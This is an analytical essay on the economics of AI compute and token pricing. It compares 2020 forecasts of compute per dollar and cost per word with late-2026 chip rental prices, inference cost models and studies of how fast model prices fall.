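Differences in dates explain part of the conflict. Epoch AI's sales study ends in December 2025, and most of the increase in rents came afterwards. For most of 2025, both buyers and renters got more performance per dollar.

The study's prices also wouldn't reflect a shortage very well. Except for the H100 and H200, each chip has one representative price for every quarter, usually from around the time it began shipping in volume. If resellers charged more for a GB200 when demand was high, the increase wouldn't appear in the study's prices.

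The difference between the price of a chip and the price of using one now matters more. When chips are plentiful, rental companies compete, and rents fall towards the cost of owning the hardware. The October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour was slightly below the cost of owning an H100, which is $1.89 an hour at 10 percent interest and late-2026 server prices. When chips are scarce, the rent is whatever the last customer to get one will pay, which depends on how much money that customer can make with the chip and hardly at all on what it cost to manufacture. Economists call the rental company's extra income a scarcity rent.

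Demand ran ahead of supply. SemiAnalysis links the rush for chips to AI agents that work through many steps at once, to image and video generators, and to AI companies with a lot of new money to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates trends in the world's capacity to run AI models and also finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

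A shortage of new chips also raises the rents of old ones, because customers who can't get a B200 take an H100. A better chip therefore doesn't necessarily give renters more compute per dollar. The B200's rent is higher than the H100's in proportion to its speed, so nearly all of the gain from better hardware goes to the B200's owner. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers in 2025 had expected cheap Blackwell compute to arrive and H100 rents to collapse instead.

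Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices to be about four times as high as a year before for LPDDR5 memory chips and about five times as high for DDR5, both common types. Server makers raised their prices by considerably more than the extra cost of the memory. Some rental companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres because the same rents would have brought a lower return, so the chips they would have installed never reached the market. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip, so they would show no change if a buyer in early 2026 paid the same for the GPU but much more for the server around it.

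Finally, peak speed is a poor measure of what some customers are paying for. A chip that generates text often has to wait for its memory or for other chips, so faster memory and connections can increase its output even if its peak speed stays the same. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips with these factors included. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, reports that on this measure the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The useful work per peak operation therefore rose by a factor of almost 1.8. If a company's chips improved as much as the average, it could have paid a 57 percent higher rent per FLOP to run agents and still paid slightly less for each unit of useful work.

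Most of this doesn't help a developer who wants to train a model. SemiAnalysis says large models with many inactive parameters run best on Nvidia's newest linked systems, but H100s can still offer the best value for training. The compute that a training budget buys shrank in 2026. This is consistent with AI services getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, but that figure includes the effect of better models as well as cheaper chips.

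### Comparing 2020 with late 2026

A fair comparison should use the same method in both years, here rented chips, 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation. The A100, the best new chip in 2020, gave Finnveden's figure of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at $1.87 an hour. A B200 at $7.21 an hour gives 4.5 × 10¹⁷.

The compute that $1 billion rents has therefore grown by a factor of only 1.9, from 2.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 11 percent a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes more than twenty years. Cotra's forecast implied that $1 billion would rent 1.1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now.

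The weakest figure here is the A100's 2020 rent of $1.87 an hour, which is implied by Finnveden's estimate rather than taken from a recorded price. A B200 is 7.21 times as fast as an A100 and happens to rent for $7.21 an hour, so the growth factor for compute per dollar equals the A100's hourly rent in 2020, in dollars. If that rent was actually $3, the compute a dollar rents has tripled.

Growth of about twofold seems to hold for large clouds as well as small ones, judging by Amazon's prices. When Amazon introduced A100s in November 2020, it listed a server with eight of them at $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per chip. Because Amazon charges more than most neoclouds, the comparison should use an Amazon price at both ends; using Silicon Data's $7.21 for the later price would give fourfold growth. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200,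 on terms that let Amazon take the chip back. At these two Amazon prices, a dollar bought 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ in 2026, a 2.1-fold increase.

The compute a dollar buys depends more on the date of the rental price than on the seller. At the November 2025 rent of about $4.60 an hour, a dollar spent on a B200 bought 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.9 times Finnveden's figure. This was an increase of 24 percent a year over five years, not very far below Cotra's forecast. A year of rising rents then cancelled more than half of the gain. If rents returned to their November 2025 level, the $1 billion line would move back up even without a new chip.

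Other ways of getting compute in late 2026 give higher figures. All the rows below use 40 percent utilisation, except the third.

| Source of compute in late 2026 | FLOP per dollar | Multiple of the 2020 line |
|---|---|---|
| B200 rented at $7.21, 16-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 |
| B200 rented at $7.21, 8-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 |
| B200 rented at $7.21, 8-bit, 30% utilisation | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 |
| H100 owned, 16-bit, interest at 10% | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 |
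| H100 owned, 16-bit, no interest | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 |
| B200 on a five-year contract, 16-bit | 0.8–1.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.5–7 |

The gain from 8-bit training is new since 2020, because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode and Nvidia first added one with the H100. The size of the gain depends on utilisation. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so if 16-bit training runs at 40 percent of its peak, 8-bit training has to exceed 20 percent of its own to be worthwhile. DeepSeek's V3 run reached only 17 percent, though 16-bit training on the same chips would probably have had low utilisation too. The third row assumes 30 percent, a more cautious guess than doubling the 16-bit figure.

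The rows for owned chips and long contracts compare an owner in 2026 with a renter in 2020, so part of the fourfold gain comes from switching from renting to owning, which could have saved a company money in 2020 too. In Epoch AI's sales data, which allow purchases to be compared with purchases, a GB200 offers 2.7 times the performance per dollar of an A100 in constant dollars, and slightly less without the inflation adjustment. These figures cover only the chip, not the server, and servers have become more expensive. So owners have gained more than renters since 2020, but on 16-bit arithmetic even they haven't reached the 4.6- to 5.6-fold gain that Cotra's forecast implies.

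Inflation narrows the gap a little. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between late 2020 and the end of 2025, so $1 billion is worth less in 2026 than when Finnveden drew the chart. In constant dollars, the amount of 16-bit compute a dollar rents has grown by a factor of at least 2.3.

Developers may also be using their chips better. If GPT-3's 21 percent utilisation was typical in 2020, a dollar of rented A100 time delivered about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and that amount has since grown by a factor of 3.6. Better utilisation would account for almost half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Utilisation can't keep improving at the same pace for long, since another doubling would take it to 80 percent.

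## Working out the cost of a word or token

The one-cent line on Finnveden's chart starts from a price. In 2020 OpenAI charged one cent for 250 tokens of GPT-3, or $40 per million tokens. At 1.4 tokens per word, that is

1.4 ÷ 250 = 0.0056 cents per word

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* assumes that the price rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The price could rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.0056 ≈ 179 before a word cost one cent, so the line is at

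174.6 × 10⁹ × 179 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹³ parameters

Finnveden compared the line with a wage of $10 an hour at 15 words a minute, which is 1.1 cents a word. Freelance writers charge 3 to 30 cents a word, which would be $27 to $270 an hour at the same speed, though their rates also have to cover research, revision and time between jobs. Finnveden thought a price of one cent a word could seriously limit a model's use for small, menial tasks, as long as the model was worse than people at everything.

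Fifteen words a minute is a sensible speed for composing text but far too slow for reading. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult, a reader paid $10 an hour costs 0.07 cents a word. The chart uses one line for both, but a line for reading should be about sixteen times lower.

Finnveden also worked out how cheaper compute would affect the cost of a word. Under the scaling law behind the chart, training compute grows with the 1.74th power of model size, because larger models need more data. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and a developer trains with ten times as much of it, the model grows by a factor of only 10^(1 ÷ 1.74) ≈ 3.8. The cost of a word therefore falls by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 2.7.

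### From parameters to dollars

The other way to estimate the cost is to start from the arithmetic:

cost per token = 2 × active parameters ÷ FLOP per dollar

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. With 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the figure for a B200 rented in late 2026, a million tokens cost

2 × 49 × 10⁹ ÷ (4.5 × 10¹⁷) × 10⁶ ≈ $0.22

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's list price at launch was $3.48 per million output tokens, which is sixteen times as much. B200 rents were lower in April, so the gap was slightly wider then.

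The gap was even larger for GPT-3. At Finnveden's 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, its arithmetic cost $1.45 per million tokens, and OpenAI charged 28 times that. Finnveden's one-cent line includes this factor of 28. If it were based on the arithmetic alone, it would be at 8.6 × 10¹⁴ parameters, to the right of the line for the brain's synapses instead of to the left.

The 40 percent utilisation behind the $0.22 is a figure for training, and chips achieve much less when they generate text. At $3.48 per million tokens, renting B200s for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would break even at a utilisation of

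0.4 × 0.22 ÷ 3.48 ≈ 2.5 percent

Whether that leaves a large profit depends on how the provider runs the model. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that the same token can cost different amounts on different chips, in different batches and with different memory layouts.

### Memory and batch size

A chip can only calculate with parameters that it has fetched from memory. In training it uses each one for thousands of tokens at a time, but a model writes an answer one token after another, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters again. Providers spread this cost by generating the next token of many conversations together, as a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the basic relation for a model that uses all its parameters. The chip time per token is the larger of

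bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ (batch size × memory speed)

2 × parameters ÷ peak FLOP/s

An H100 fetches about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. With 16-bit parameters, which take up two bytes each, fetching the parameters takes as long as doing the arithmetic at a batch of about 300 conversations. With a single conversation, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for parameters and does about a three-hundredth of the arithmetic it could.

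Models with many inactive parameters need far larger batches, because different conversations use different parts of the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts. Yuan and Long (2026) calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that with 4-bit parameters, an H100 would need a batch of about 148 conversations for an ordinary model and 4,700 for DeepSeek-R1. A server with eight H100s can hold only about 2,200 long conversations in memory.

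Erdil's formulas also give a rough cost for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its files take up 865 gigabytes, and a B200 fetches about 7.7 × 10¹² bytes a second. At $7.21 an hour, fetching all the parameters once costs

865 × 10⁹ ÷ (7.7 × 10¹²) × 7.21 ÷ 3,600 ≈ $0.000225

however many chips share the work. The model has 33 times as many parameters in total as it uses for one token. If all of them belonged to experts and conversations picked experts at random, a batch of b conversations would use a share of 1 − (1 − 1/33)^b.

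| Conversations in the batch | Share of parameters fetched | Memory cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $6.90 |
| 10 | 27% | $6.00 |
| 100 | 96% | $2.15 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $0.22 |

The first ten users hardly reduce the cost per token, because each of them needs parameters that the others don't. The cost of fetching the parameters doesn't fall to that of the arithmetic until there are about 1,000 conversations.

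Measured costs for DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, differ by even more. Yuan and Long put the cost at $21 per million output tokens on one server with eight H100s and 16 users, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 H100s. Both figures use the same hardware cost of about $2.60 per chip-hour. By their throughput numbers, utilisation was about 0.25 percent on the server and 21 percent on the cluster. Yuan and Long use the comparison to argue for a chip with more memory and less compute, and a single server is an unusually poor way to run this model. But the comparison still shows why a small company can't match a large provider's price by renting the same chips. At 21 percent utilisation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $0.42 per million tokens on B200s, an eighth of its launch price.

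### What customers pay for speed

Larger batches save money but slow down each answer. Yuan and Long's single server could cut its cost to $9.41 by serving 100 users, but each would receive only six tokens a second. Erdil modelled this trade-off by assuming that customers value faster tokens more, and fitted the strength of that preference to providers' actual speeds and prices. For DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size as R1, the best compromise was 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million, with H100s at $2 an hour. This uses about 4 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. At the same utilisation on B200s, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about $2.20 per million tokens, which would account for most of the $3.48.

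Speculative decoding lets providers generate more tokens each time they fetch the large model's weights from memory. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass. Erdil calculates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token if the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafted tokens.

List prices show how much speed is worth to some customers. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra at $20 for batch jobs, $40 as standard, $80 in fast mode and $120 in "Ultrafast" mode. The Ultrafast price will double to $240 in March 2027. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, from the cloud company Doubleword, lists a million output tokens from an updated DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $3.96 in real time and $1.98 for customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

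Speed also explains why output costs more than input. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip uses each fetched parameter many times. Erdil estimates that utilisation is three to five times higher for reading than for writing at practical speeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price is $8 for input and $40 for output, five times as much.

### Context length

For each token in a conversation, a model stores intermediate values in the KV cache, which it has to fetch again for every new token it generates. Batching doesn't reduce this fetching, because each conversation has its own cache.

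Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. It stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context, so after 100,000 tokens it has to read 36 gigabytes from memory to generate the next one. On H100s at $2 an hour each, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. The arithmetic with the model's parameters costs about $0.35 per million output tokens at 40 percent utilisation.

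Newer designs need much less memory and arithmetic for long contexts. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token as Mistral Large 2. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its cache is a tenth the size, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Long prompts can still cost extra. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra*.

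### Idle capacity

Rented chips cost the same whether or not anyone is using them, so the cost per token depends on how heavily they are used. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) tested three small open models on H100s at different request rates. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Each request asked for 256 tokens, so at the lower rate the two chips running the model produced 256 tokens a second. They rented for $13.96 an hour in total, which works out to about $15.15 per million tokens, close to the measured cost. One request a second is 86,400 a day, which many businesses would consider heavy use.

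In Patil's tests, the cost at one request a second was 17 to 36 times the lowest cost for the same model and number format. Large providers have steadier demand because they combine many customers, but they still have quiet hours. According to its *Models & Pricing*, DeepSeek charges half price outside its peak hours, which are seven hours a day from Monday to Friday, so the discount applies for almost 80 percent of the week.

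### Margin

The rest of the gap is profit and the research, staff and other costs that a provider has to recover. When several companies host the same open model, their prices give some idea of how large this part is. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine hosts of that model, DeepSeek's cheaper one. At peak times, five of them, including DeepSeek, charge $1.20 per million output tokens. Others charge $0.54 to $0.96, and one charges $0.42 during a promotion. If $0.54 covers a host's costs, more than half of the $1.20 is margin for any host that runs the model as efficiently. In 2024, Erdil found that the prices of two Llama 3 models were less than twice what the providers paid to rent the chips.

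DeepSeek's prices have changed much more than its costs could have. By August 2026, DeepSeek was charging $0.87 for a million output tokens from V4-Pro, a quarter of the launch price. By early September the peak price was $3.96, though the number of active parameters had not changed. A price of $0.87 would cover the rent of B200s at 10 percent utilisation, which a large cluster can achieve, so the launch price probably included a wide margin. But a company can sell below cost for a while to attract customers, and DeepSeek may pay quite different amounts for its chips.

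A list price is therefore a poor guide to the size of a closed model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's price has been between 4 and 18 times the cost of its arithmetic. Applying the same range of ratios to GPT-6.2 Astra's price gives an estimate of 0.5 to 2.3 trillion active parameters.

### List prices in cents per word

With a price in dollars per million tokens, the conversion is

cents per word = price × tokens per word ÷ 10,000

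The table uses 1.25 tokens per word for the 2026 models and 1.4 for GPT-3. Cached input is text that the provider has processed recently and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. The prices for the closed models come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The prices for V4.1-Flash are the peak rates in *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*.

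| Model | Dollars per million tokens (input / cached / output) | Cents per word, input | Cents per word, cached input | Cents per word, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 40 / – / 40 | 0.0056 | – | 0.0056 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 0.40 / 40 | 0.0010 | 0.00005 | 0.0050 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 / 0.20 / 40 | 0.0010 | 0.000025 | 0.0050 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 / 0.20 / 20 | 0.0005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
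| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.30 / 0.006 / 1.20 | 0.00004 | 0.0000008 | 0.00015 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost as much per output token as OpenAI charged for GPT-3 (1 cent per 250 tokens), although they are far more capable. Gemini 4 Argon cost half as much until a promotion ended on 30 November 2026. All the 2026 output prices in the table are at most 1/200 of a cent per word, and input costs even less. Paying a person $10 an hour to read 240 words a minute costs about 70 times as much per word as uncached input to GPT-6.2 Astra.

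The one-cent line can also be redrawn with these prices. At its launch price, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a word for 0.00044 cents, so a word would cost one cent at about 2,300 times its size:

49 × 10⁹ × 2,300 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ active parameters

V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026), and gives the same result at its peak price. The line has therefore risen by a factor of 3.6 since 2020. At the other prices DeepSeek has charged for V4-Pro, the line would be between 1.0 and 4.5 × 10¹⁴.

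Extending a price this far is risky because cost is only roughly proportional to size. In Erdil's model, Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and costs 4.9 times as much per token with 8-bit parameters, at a somewhat lower speed. With 16-bit parameters it costs about 14 times as much, partly because the model no longer fits on a single server with eight H100s and must send data between servers. Just storing a model with 10¹⁴ parameters in 8-bit form would take more than 1,000 H100s.

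### Reasoning tokens and the price of a finished word

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Customers often don't see this text, but they pay for it. Google Cloud, for example, has a single output price for "response and reasoning". The cost of a word that the customer can use is therefore

cents per finished word = output price × (visible + reasoning tokens per finished word) ÷ 10,000

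GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens in April 2026, so one cent bought about 330 tokens. If the model used that many tokens for each finished word, its cost reached the 2020 line of one cent per word, even though its listed price was about 270 times lower. At late-2026 prices, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reach the line at 250 tokens per finished word, Gemini 4 Argon at 500, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 8,300.

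The cost per word depends mostly on the length of the answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra uses 5,000 tokens, nearly all of them for reasoning, to solve a problem and explain the solution in 20 words, it uses 250 tokens per word, and each word costs one cent. If it uses 5,000 tokens to plan a 1,000-word essay and another 1,250 to write it, each word costs 0.025 cents, one-fortieth as much.

The price lists don't give a typical ratio of reasoning to visible tokens, and a single value would mean little because the ratio changes with the task and with how much effort the user asks for. Users can measure it for their own work, since providers report how many reasoning tokens a request used. The limits on output length show how high the ratio can go. GPT-6 Astra can produce 128,000 tokens in one response, which costs $6.40 at $50 per million. A response that used all of them would cost more than one cent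 per finished word if the answer were shorter than 640 words. For Gemini 4, which can produce a million tokens for $20 with Argon, the threshold is 2,000 words. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which can produce 384,000 tokens for $1.52 at its peak price in September, it is about 150 words. Few requests will come close to these limits, but a cost of one cent per finished word is possible at current prices.

For agents, which work through a task in many steps, reading can cost more than writing. Suppose an agent using GPT-6.2 Astra takes 50 steps to write a 1,000-word report. At each step it reads the same 100,000 words of documents and writes 250 tokens.

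| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the documents in the cache | 125,000 | $10 | $1.25 |
| Rereading them 49 times | 6,125,000 | $0.40 | $2.45 |
| Writing | 12,500 | $40 | $0.50 |
| Total | | | $4.20 |

The report costs 0.42 cents a word, which is 84 times the listed output price. Reading accounts for 88 percent of the cost. Without the cache, all 6.25 million input tokens would cost $8 per million, and the report would cost about 5 cents a word, within the range of freelance rates.

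The finished word is also the fairer basis for comparison with people. A writer's speed of 15 words a minute includes thinking time, but a token price covers the model's thinking only if the reasoning tokens are counted. Selecting and checking drafts can add to the cost. If a customer uses one draft in three, the cost per word used triples. Paying someone $10 an hour to read the text once and check it adds 0.07 cents a word, fourteen times the price of generating it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

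### Changes of tokenizer

A new tokenizer can change the cost of a text even if the price per token stays the same. If a developer replaces a tokenizer that produces 1.25 tokens per English word with one that produces 1.4, the same text costs 12 percent more. The difference can be larger in other languages. Command R+ would cost about a third less than GPT-4 for the Chinese poetry in Villalobos and colleagues' comparison if both models had the same price per token.

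Developers have reasons other than raising prices to change tokenizers. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token takes longer to generate because the model has to score every entry in the vocabulary. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports tests of this trade-off on an A100. The cheapest vocabulary had 32,768 entries for one conversation at a time and 524,288 for batches of 64, because one fetch of the vocabulary from memory serves the whole batch. A provider that serves large batches can therefore save money with a larger vocabulary, and may charge more per token but less for the same text. The best way to compare two models' prices is to run the same text through both tokenizers and multiply each token count by that model's price per token.

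## How fast the price of a token falls

An output token from OpenAI's best model costs as much as one from GPT-3 did in 2020, yet the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That estimate is for a model of fixed capability, not for the best model on sale. People who write about AI prices often confuse three series:

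- the price of fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a given benchmark score;
- the price of the top model, which is what a developer charges for the best model it sells;
- spending per task, which is the price of a token times the number of tokens it takes to get something done.

The price of a given level of performance falls very quickly. But the price of the top model has fallen little since 2020, and people who use the best models are spending more per task.

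### The price of fixed performance

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast token prices had fallen for models that reached given scores on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), coding (HumanEval), two sets of maths problems, and a rating based on people's votes between chatbots. Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch AI then selected each later model that reached the threshold at a new record-low price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. The prices are averages that give input tokens three times the weight of output tokens.

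These are the record-low prices for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond:

| Date | Model | Dollars per million tokens | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 | 33 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 | 50 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 | 36 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 | 33 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 39 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 | 53 |

The fitted line falls 40x a year. Using only the first and last prices gives a slower decline:

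(37.50 ÷ 0.12)^(1 ÷ 1.75 years) ≈ 27x a year

Most of the drop came in a few months of 2024. It was a little less sudden than it appears in the table, because Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash in August 2024 but Epoch AI seems to have dated the lower price to the model's launch. GPT-4's score is also low for this benchmark, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

Across all benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The 900x figure is for GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond and is based on four prices, the fewest Epoch AI would accept, over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, cost $0.12 in December. That is a 62-fold drop, which becomes 900x when the fitted pace is extended to a full year.

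The rate also depends heavily on one test result. Phi 4 scored 53 percent, the same as GPT-4o, and would not have counted if it had scored one point lower. Epoch AI gives the standard error of its scores on this benchmark as about 3 percentage points. Replacing Phi 4 with the next cheap models in Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, lowers the rate to roughly 150x a year.

Prices fall more slowly in the series that cover more time. The 9x decline is in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, over eighteen months. The longest series tracks the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, with nine prices over nearly three years, and shows a fall of about 12x a year.

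Epoch AI found that the fastest price declines all began after January 2024. When it excluded earlier prices, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. It took this as a sign that the decline had sped up, which may be right, but excluding those prices also shortened the series. Epoch AI was less sure that the fastest declines would last.

Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, as quoted by PYMNTS, reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or a little over 20x a year. This is probably not separate evidence from Epoch AI's table, which has the same two prices, $20 and $0.07, for the same months. On a logarithmic scale, about two fifths of the fall came in roughly the first three months, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with a version that cost a tenth as much.

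### The cost of a whole benchmark

A price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the reasoning tokens. It takes token counts from Epoch AI's test runs and prices from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, it uses the cheapest provider. Its largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

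They then fitted this equation:

log(benchmark cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The constant c gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main estimates cover only models on the price-performance frontier. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. The table gives the yearly decline, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. AIME is a maths competition, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software.

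| Benchmark | Frontier, all models | Frontier, open models | Every model | Every open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4–11.5) | 4.6x (2.2–9.6) | 3.8x | 1.2x |
| AIME | 11.7x (5.3–25.9) | 4.7x (1.9–11.3) | 7.0x | 2.7x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7–32) | – | 1.6x | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the frontier results as a price decline of 5x to 10x a year. The software result is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero decline.

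The measured decline depends heavily on which models are included. Among open models on GPQA Diamond, it shrinks from 4.6x to 1.2x when the sample includes every model instead of only those on the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues argue that customers would normally choose a frontier model, and that developers may have designed the others for something else, such as speed. That is reasonable for a customer who cares about this benchmark. But limiting the sample to the frontier also removes new models that cost more without scoring higher, which makes a decline easier to find.

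### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Part of any price fall can come from thinner profit margins, which can't shrink forever. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to separate this from technical progress. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They treated the decline for open models as technical, and the extra decline for all models as the effect of competition. Then they divided the technical part by the improvement in hardware:

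total decline = algorithms × hardware × competition

GPQA Diamond: 3.22 × 1.43 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3

AIME: 3.28 × 1.43 × 2.49 ≈ 11.7

The estimate for algorithms is about 3x a year on both benchmarks. The estimate for competition is too uncertain to be useful, because it differs greatly between the two benchmarks and the intervals behind it are very wide.

Gundlach and colleagues make a small mistake in the hardware factor. They assume that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. The Epoch AI study they cite found that performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, which gives a factor of 1.3 and raises the estimate for algorithms to about 3.5x. However, compute per dollar of chips sold roughly doubled each year from mid-2024. A hardware factor of 2 would lower the estimate for algorithms to 2.3x.

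"Algorithms" here means all gains that remain after accounting for hardware and competition. In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide these gains into two kinds. Some let a model reach the same score with fewer active parameters, for example by training a small model on a large one's output. Others, such as speculative decoding, reduce the cost per parameter. The same researchers also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices.

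The method could still wrongly attribute other savings to better algorithms. If an open model attracts more customers, its hosts can fill larger batches, which lowers the cost per token without any new technique. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the small, cheap providers in their data. But the cost per token depends so strongly on batch size that even modest growth in demand could affect the estimate.

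### Why the two studies differ

Gundlach and colleagues say they found much slower price declines than Epoch AI did because they counted tokens, studied a later period, and had nearly ten times as many models per fit.

Counting tokens matters mainly for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. For the other models, Epoch AI found that the cost of running a whole benchmark usually fell as fast as the price per token. Where the two rates differed most, they were 200x and 400x a year.

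The later period is a weaker explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was new, but Epoch AI's fastest declines came after January 2024, and the two datasets overlap for about ten months.

The number of models probably matters most, since one small model could change an Epoch AI estimate from 150x to 900x. The level of performance matters too. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by score, which is closer to Epoch AI's method, the cost of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31x a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7x.

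For a general forecast, a fall of 5x to 10x a year is the better estimate. Roodman and Bye's 13x is a little above that range. A rate of 30x or 40x is plausible for a year or so after a model first reaches a new level of performance, while developers are still learning to get the same score from a much smaller model.

### The price of the top model

The next table tracks the price of the best general model that each company sold. Each price is (3 × input price + output price) ÷ 4, which is Epoch AI's weighting. The prices from 2021 to 2024 also come from Epoch AI.

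| Developer | Model | Date | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 2020 | 40 |
| | GPT-3 | November 2021 | 60 |
| | GPT-3 | September 2022 | 20 |
| | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 37.50 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 15 |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7.50 |
| | GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | 4.38 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 10–11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | late 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 30 |
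| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 6 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 2.19 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 8 |

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from PYMNTS, which gives its input price as $5 and says output costs five to six times as much.

OpenAI's price has fallen by a factor of 2.5 since 2020, or about 14 percent a year. The entire drop came from cheaper input, because output costs $40 per million tokens now, as it did in 2020. Since the second half of 2024, the top price has risen at all three companies, by a factor of 2.7 at Anthropic and 3.7 at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's price is still about half what it charged for Claude 3 Opus.

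The low point in 2024 is partly due to which models the table includes. Epoch AI's data leave out reasoning models, some of which cost more than GPT-4o. Within 2026, the price of a million output tokens rose from $30 for GPT-5.5 in April to $50 for GPT-6 Astra, then fell to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

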